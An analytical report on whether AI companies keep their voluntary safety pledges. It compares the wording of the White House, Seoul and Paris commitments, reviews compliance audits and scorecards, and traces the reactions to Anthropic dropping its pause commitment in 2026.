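Without criticism, a government that made a 5% cut, a fifth of what it had promised, had an approval rating only nine points lower than one that kept its whole promise. The gap grew to about thirty points if foreign governments criticised only violators. Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 22 points, but by only 8 if the government apologised and promised to do better. Telling other countries not to meddle did little to reduce the damage.

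Companies that make vague AI pledges will probably often do something like the 5% cut, making some effort but less than a strict reader expected. Criticism from journalists and campaign groups could therefore matter a great deal. Tingley and Tomz cite other research in which companies earned goodwill by taking partial steps on the environment, but criticism from campaign groups could take some of it away.

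But the critics in the experiment could show that the pledge had been broken, because 5 is less than 25. A company that promised "appropriate" testing can reply that its testing was appropriate. Tingley and Tomz tested an apology and a defiant reply, but they did not test a claim to have kept the promise, which is the defence that vague wording makes easiest.

People who work on climate policy also expect public comparison to have an effect. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports a survey of more than 800 people registered for UN climate conferences, in which 77% supported naming and shaming and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect. These are informed forecasts, though, from people who have spent years working on the process.

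### Lists that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that issues legally non-binding recommendations on preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2010 it began a new process of publicly listing countries with serious shortcomings. Julia Morse found in a 2019 article that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that the listing led significantly more countries to criminalize terrorist financing.

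The FATF process deals with both parts of d. Assessors examine each country's laws and practices, so somebody sees the conduct. They grade the country on each recommendation separately, and the FATF decides whether its failures are serious enough for the list. A bank then only has to check whether a country is listed and doesn't need to interpret the recommendations itself.

Banks also had strong reasons of their own to react, because a bank that handles criminal money can face heavy fines at home. The non-binding standards for countries therefore worked partly because banks faced binding rules. By Downs and Jones's test, a bank that withdraws to avoid this risk seems to be acting out of distrust, because it is protecting itself. But the governments that run the FATF also intended the lists to put pressure on countries, and in the worst cases they ask each other to take countermeasures. The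 effect Morse found is therefore probably part reputational penalty and part coercion. The banks also distrusted a country's financial controls rather than its promises in general.

### The wording of four AI pledges

The important differences between the four main AI pledges are in their precision and in who judges compliance.

| Pledge | Who promised what | By when | Past what threshold | Evidence | Judge |
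|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies at first: eight promises, including internal and external testing | "Immediately" | None | Public reports on what models can and can't do | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first: publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, and hold back models whose risks stay too high | Framework due by the next summit, in February 2025 | Each company sets its own | The framework and public updates, with exceptions for sensitive information | Mainly the company |
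| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | First dates are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | Reports to the board committee | An auditor that the company chooses, and its own board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Companies: disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, support outside testing "where appropriate". Governments: channels for whistleblowers | No dates | None | Published test findings that are not sensitive | National authorities and outside evaluators, none named |

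The 2023 commitments include few ways to check compliance. Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Even summaries by lawyers differ on what the companies promised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes a commitment to "internal and external red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* says "internal and/or external". Under the second version, a company that tested its models only with its own staff would have met the commitment.

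The September 2026 accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

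Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does in one respect, since on 1 January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no. But the dated promises concern procedure, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on a narrow contract, receive an alarming report in 2028, and still have met every deadline.

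President Trump's phrase "morally binding" does not make the accord more precise. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government did not announce a way to enforce the accord. Trump also told reporters that the models are so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. If he is right, the auditors will also find it hard.

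The task force has since warned AI developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This may give developers a good reason to comply, but out of fear of punishment rather than concern for reputation.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, but that each company was committed to them "regardless of whether this is required". A signer that later drops its auditor can therefore hardly defend itself by saying that no law required one.

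The wording of the Paris Call is looser. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing is its existing practice. Developers "commit" to building shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is not a promise they could break.

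The promise about shutdown mechanisms is one of the clearer ones because it explicitly covers training and internal use. A developer with no way to stop a training run would have broken it, although outsiders might never find out. Governments also made a fairly clear promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. That promise has no deadline, so a government that has set up nothing can say it is still working on it.

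Official versions of the Paris Call also differ on who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments, but lists only nine companies, leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. If Sakana AI later refused all outside testing, its critics would first have to establish whether it had made the pledge.

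The texts also differ slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The addition doesn't oblige anyone to verify anything in particular, but critics could quote it.

### When is a risk "intolerable"?

The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding promise of the four. As AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the drafters evidently saw the danger of vagueness.

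Some conduct would plainly break these promises:

- A company publishes no safety framework by the February 2025 summit.
- It publishes a framework that contains no thresholds.
- It changes its approach and gives no public explanation.
- Its own assessment finds that a model is over the threshold even with every available safeguard, and it releases the model anyway.

The last case matters most for safety, but a company could usually avoid it by making a more favourable assessment. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives beginners "significant" help in making a biological weapon. An outside laboratory tests the company's new model and reports significant help, but the company's own testers call the help modest. Under the commitments, companies develop and deploy models further only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so the company can follow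 its own testers and claim to have complied.

Or it could accept the laboratory's finding and argue that it has "adequately mitigated" the risk. Perhaps its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company and its critics could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

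The company could also raise the threshold shortly before the release. The signers said their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain any changes publicly, so a company that publishes its reasons has kept that part of the pledge. It might argue that competitors already sell equally dangerous models and that one more adds little risk. The commitments also allow this argument, because companies may define thresholds using safeguards, deployment contexts or "other relevant risk factors". Raising the threshold this way would be a withdrawal rather than a breach.

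An honest company might need any of these defences. But an audience doesn't have to prove a breach before it lowers its trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable company needs such a defence for 30% of its releases and an unreliable one for 60%, and that observers initially think a company is equally likely to be either. After one release that needs a defence, they should put the chance that the company is unreliable at 67%, and after three in a row, at 89%, even if they never all agree that it broke its pledge.

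Even a vague pledge can put some of a company's reputation at stake, as long as the same people keep watching and remember its earlier excuses. A company has much less to lose if it expects its audience to forget each episode before the next.

The Seoul commitments also require each company to replace the word "intolerable" with its own thresholds, much as the Paris Agreement requires each country to choose its own target. A company's framework can therefore be much more precise than the pledge behind it, and easier to break. But a company can set itself an easy target. In their third climate experiment, Tingley and Tomz found that after a pledge to cut emissions by only 10%, support for a 25% cut over a 10% cut fell from 36% to 28%, because the pledge made the smaller cut look sufficient. A 30% pledge was also less effective than a 25% pledge, because neither cut would have kept the promise.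 Similarly, weak thresholds in an AI company's framework may make weak precautions look like a promise kept, while thresholds that nobody could meet may make a serious effort look no better than a token one.

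## How far have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

Most of the largest AI developers have published the safety documents they promised, while many smaller signatories have not. It is much harder to tell whether companies follow those documents, because the researchers who audit them rely mainly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. To decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, they checked whether it named such a team and documented giving it adequate resources or authority. They used only material the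 companies themselves released by 31 December 2024.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. The disagreements arose largely because the wording was ambiguous and the companies' documentation was uneven. An audience that had studied the pledges less closely would probably disagree more.

The average score was 53%, though other versions of the paper give 52% and 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for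 helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 23% instead. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in a chart.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so have little to protect. Wang and colleagues still think companies could disclose more, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight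 security.

A zero should reduce trust more if companies that keep their promises usually publish proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers think a company is 70% likely to protect its weights properly. Of the companies that do, 40% publish proof, and companies that don't protect their weights have no proof to publish. If observers search and find nothing, they should lower their estimate to 58%. If every company that protected its weights published proof, the same result should lower the estimate to 0%.

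A point does not prove compliance either. The average score for watermarking, or marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got full marks. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

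The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself.

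Extra time probably doesn't explain the gap, since the September signatories had over 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The Forum has also published technical guidance on carrying out such pledges, and its members are all developers of advanced models, the kind of company the commitments mainly describe.

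The researchers make three recommendations for future pledges:

- Commitments should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
- They should fit the company, or its place in the AI supply chain. The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.
- The public should be able to verify them. Companies could publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

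By these standards, the 2026 White House accord improves on the 2023 commitments in precision but not in public verification.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

Outsiders could easily check one of the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. Three companies had already published frameworks when they signed in May 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind just before the Seoul summit.

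The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the 16 original signatories and reported nine days after the deadline that ten had not fully met the pledge. According to the ITU report's summary of the tracker, four of the ten had partly met the commitments and six had fallen short. The Midas Project also graded the companies, giving six an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. Even a company that fulfilled the pledge could get a mediocre grade, because the group found the risk thresholds vague in all the frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

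Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The most recent full count is in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other eight failed to honour their commitment, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. But according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that METR counted. At least two companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026.

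The number also depends on what a framework has to contain. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. The Seoul pledge calls for all three, so a strict count could be six of the twenty companies. A lenient count could include all twelve, plus IBM and Samsung, for a total of fourteen.

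### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, each choosing how to weight the indicators. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

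The table sets these grades beside the companies' Seoul record and their scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Published a framework | AI Safety Index, 2026 | White House score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) | 80% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.01) | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) | 67% |
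| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- (0.88) | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- (0.87) | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F (0.47) | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) | Not a signatory |

The index is a poor measure of promise-keeping, because only one of its 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments and most of the others are unrelated to pledges. The experts grade companies against absolute standards, so a company that promised little and did little scores badly even if it kept its promises.

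A company can also score relatively well after weakening a promise. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still ranked first in the index. In Guzman's terms, the index is closer to a measure of good citizenship than of compliance.

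### Publishing a framework and following it

To follow its safety framework, a company has to test each new model properly, report the results honestly to whoever decides on the release, and add safeguards or hold the model back if it crosses a threshold. Outsiders can read the framework and sometimes a report of the tests, but they usually can't tell whether the company left out an unfavorable result or an executive overruled the safety team.

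Most audits assess companies' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is an especially thorough example, with 65 judgements on each of twelve frameworks. But a company could get a better grade by rewriting its framework without changing its practices.

The Future of Life Institute tracks how far companies have implemented their safety frameworks, but it acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's status is based on its own answer to the institute's survey.

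Some evidence about conduct does become public. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In such cases auditors depend on disclosures by the company, a former employee or a journalist, so a more secretive company may look more compliant than it is.

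Companies also revise their safety policies while people are auditing them. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and another four between February and May 2026. To judge whether a particular release complied, an auditor must first establish which version applied at the time.

Another approach is to test the models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that scores how models behave as autonomous agents. The scores varied widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. Such testing depends less on what a company discloses, but a bad result shows a broken pledge only if the company had promised a better one.

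### Did the pledges change what companies did?

Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether signing changed the companies' behavior, because they did not score the companies beforehand. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, months before the first signatures, so it could have included work finished before signing. The researchers suspect that the July signatories' practices already suited the commitments. If so, the pledge may have worked as a screen, as von Stein thought the IMF's Article VIII did.

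The Seoul pledge is better evidence of an effect, at least on publishing. Only three signatories had a framework before the summit, and by the February 2025 deadline ten of the original 16 had complied at least partly. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the governor signed it in September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, so it can't explain what companies published by the deadline. Some of them may have been preparing for regulation anyway, but a public promise with a date probably got several companies to write a framework sooner than they otherwise would have.

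There is little evidence that the companies also changed their testing or release decisions. Since January 2026, it has also become harder to attribute any improvement to the pledge, because a company that improves its framework may just be complying with California law.

Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't help much either. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven have published a framework. Neither non-signatory has, but both are Chinese, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, hasn't published one either. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because their regulators have different expectations. Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, also has a better overall grade than xAI and Mistral, which did.

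Of the eight companies also in the previous edition of the index, one improved its grade, three kept the same grade and four received a lower one. Changes in the grading may explain part of the decline, since the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel.

### One signal or several?

The scorecards differ less in how they rank the companies than in how highly they rate them. Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both graded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their rankings differ only in whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. The Midas Project also put Anthropic first. But OpenAI can advertise its 83% from Wang and colleagues, while its critics can quote its C from the institute. The grades differ partly because Wang and colleagues gave points for meeting a minimum standard, whereas the institute's experts judged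 whether a company's precautions were good enough.

Scorecards may also agree partly because they share sources. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, and drew on SaferAI's evidence. If both rate a company's framework highly, that is weaker confirmation than two independent investigations would provide.

Different audiences can take different messages from the same scorecard, depending on how it is reported. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised the weakened commitments, which bear on whether companies keep their promises. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as a question about vendors' safety controls, and warned that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A business that reads this learns that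 all the leading suppliers are mediocre, so it has little reason to switch between them.

AI companies' customers and investors have several scorecards to choose from and usually no duty to read any of them, whereas banks check the FATF's single list of countries.

The closest thing to such a list is the record of which Seoul signatories have published a safety framework, and different counts largely agree on it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published one, so the record can't be used to rank them. The clearest failures are companies such as Mistral and Inflection, whose models are less advanced and whose broken promises are probably less dangerous.

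## What did breaking or dropping a safety pledge cost an AI company?

AI companies that broke or dropped safety pledges have lost the trust of some safety researchers, but there is no documented case of one losing a major contract, a licence or funding as a result. Anthropic received the heaviest penalty so far because it kept to its stated limits and refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models.

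### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that had to be ready before the company's models became dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they weren't.

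Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy also had an escape clause, which became broader over time. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help to prevent. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

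The promise to pause therefore always depended partly on competitors, but anyone who relied on it could expect Anthropic to start with strong safeguards and relax them only if others fell short. Under version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic instead starts with weaker requirements for future models and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. It had once promised to protect its model weights against theft by hostile states, but now only recommends this to the industry as a whole.

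Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was similar. It also promised a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Anthropic withdrew the pledge rather than breaking it, since it announced the change before any publicly known case in which the old rule would have forced it to stop.

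### Why Anthropic said it had to change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had worked for the earlier safety levels but could not work for the later ones. One problem was deciding when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

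One company might also be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by then, but they had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

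Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused and nobody else did, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Whether that is true depends on how much Anthropic's presence improves what others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 8. If the competitors' 8 points would rise to 10 without Anthropic's research and example, a lone pause would raise the total risk from 9 to 10. If they would rise only to 8.5, the pause would lower the total to 8.5. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing that a pause would raise the risk.

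Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic thought its policy had turned out badly, and the concern for reputation that Keohane relied on did not make the company keep it. G in the compliance condition was probably very large, because Anthropic could have lost its position in one of the fastest-growing markets in history by pausing.

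### A broken promise or an honest revision?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively as they studied it. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause later, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency in return, which they thought was the best of the three.

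They also point out that the pledge Anthropic gave up had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because such a release would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They doubt that Anthropic will face the same reaction if it admits in a report that the risk is too high but defends the release. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency.

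The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought announcing the change was better than silently breaking the rule later. But he considered the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the old policy and Anthropic had let them. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

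When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, publicly answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought critics were taking Hubinger's remark out of context. But he conceded that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

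The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas agreed that it had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Anthropic gained from its pledge much as Hathaway suspected some states gain from signing human rights treaties.

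The two sides agree on most of the facts. Habryka even thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable, since a promise is worth little if a good reason excuses breaking it.

Anthropic lost less trust among people who had little trust in it to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he had never had any confidence in the policy, so the change did not surprise him. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would pause. On Guzman's account, the pledge may therefore have put less of Anthropic's reputation at stake among sceptics than its wording suggested.

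Anthropic suffered a reputational penalty in the strict sense among people who had believed its pledge. When Thomas wrote that the company was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and proposed "intending" instead. Mowshowitz likewise no longer wants to hear the company call anything a commitment. Neither can fine Anthropic or refuse it a licence, but both will trust its next promise less.

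A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had also stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value, but was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. A company that expects this treatment may decide it is safer to make no safety promises.

### How each audience reacted

Safety researchers and their allies reacted most visibly. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Six days later, the center's newsletter reported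 more than 1,000 signatures (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

The dropped pledge was one of several complaints. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the center cited the February change and also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The word "quietly" is hard to defend for the February change, because Anthropic published its reasons and major newspapers covered them.

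The signatories also had different motives. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, presumably signed for some reason other than wanting Anthropic to pause. Others had distrusted the company for years. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who described the February change as dropping a "veneer of safety", thought Anthropic's policies had always neglected the harm that current chatbots do.

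A more recent dispute had also angered safety advocates. In October, somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive. A November poll of safety researchers could not have separated anger about the bill from anger about the pledge unless it had asked about each.

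Public officials who oversee pension money also raised concerns before the share sale. In October the New York City comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its plans until it resolved questions about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. In November officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to the company with three demands, summarised by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026): that it explain how it would manage the catastrophic risks it warned about, give shareholders more power over the founders, and report how delays in releasing models could affect its finances.

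Eastmoney's account of the letter does not mention the dropped pledge, and New Mexico's treasurer said that every AI company should meet the same demands. State officials also write such letters for other reasons. The Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026) describes a June letter to SpaceX about its share structure and board independence. Anthropic's sale still went ahead on schedule.

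The clearest staff loss was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes before. But Coxon objected to the race itself, and he might have resigned even if the pause pledge had still been in force. He thought Anthropic's employees understood the dangers well and were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

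Most Anthropic employees had strong reasons to stay. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares. Anyone who wanted to leave for a more cautious developer would have had trouble finding one, since the other leading companies had also weakened their pause pledges.

Anthropic kept gaining customers. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. The number of customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months also grew more than twelvefold, to over 11,900. Some businesses may have gone elsewhere because of the pledge, but their absence would be hard to detect amid such rapid growth. If the change had driven away 5% of Anthropic's large customers, their number would have grown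 about 12.6-fold without it instead of twelvefold, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference.

### What the share price can and can't show

Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares. In February, the month of the policy change, private investors had valued the company at $380 billion. Its IPO price of $83 a share, above the planned range, valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares rose 17% to close at just over $97, which valued the company at $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

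This is good evidence that dropping the pledge did not shut Anthropic out of the capital markets, but it doesn't show whether the company suffered a smaller loss. Economists usually measure such losses with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price with the changes at similar companies on the day of the news. If a company dropped a pledge and its shares fell 4% while its competitors' fell 1%, they would attribute about 3 percentage points of the fall to the news, provided nothing else had happened to the company that day. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February, so there is no such figure for the policy change. By November, investors had known about the change for almost nine months.

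There is also no good comparison, because no otherwise identical company kept its pledge and sold shares in the same week. US stock indexes were at seven-month lows on the day of the debut, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), while Nvidia had just reported much better results than analysts expected. Anthropic's valuation fell short of the more than $2 trillion it had once hoped for, but the weak market is at least as plausible an explanation as lost trust, and the first-day rise in the share price is evidence against lost trust.

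It is unclear which reaction would count as a penalty. An investor who cares mainly about profit may have welcomed the end of a promise that could have kept the company from selling its best product. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are bad for business, its share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure it. If he is right, a high share price could partly reflect investors' expectation that Anthropic will not pause.

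### The delay in November

On the day of the debut, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. This new pledge is vaguer than the one Anthropic dropped in February, because it has no thresholds and leaves the company to judge its own confidence.

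Eleven days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

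Anthropic's delay of its next model can be read as a sign that the company holds back when it thinks it should, even when no rule forces it to. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, and legal experts had warned that shareholders might make such decisions harder. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

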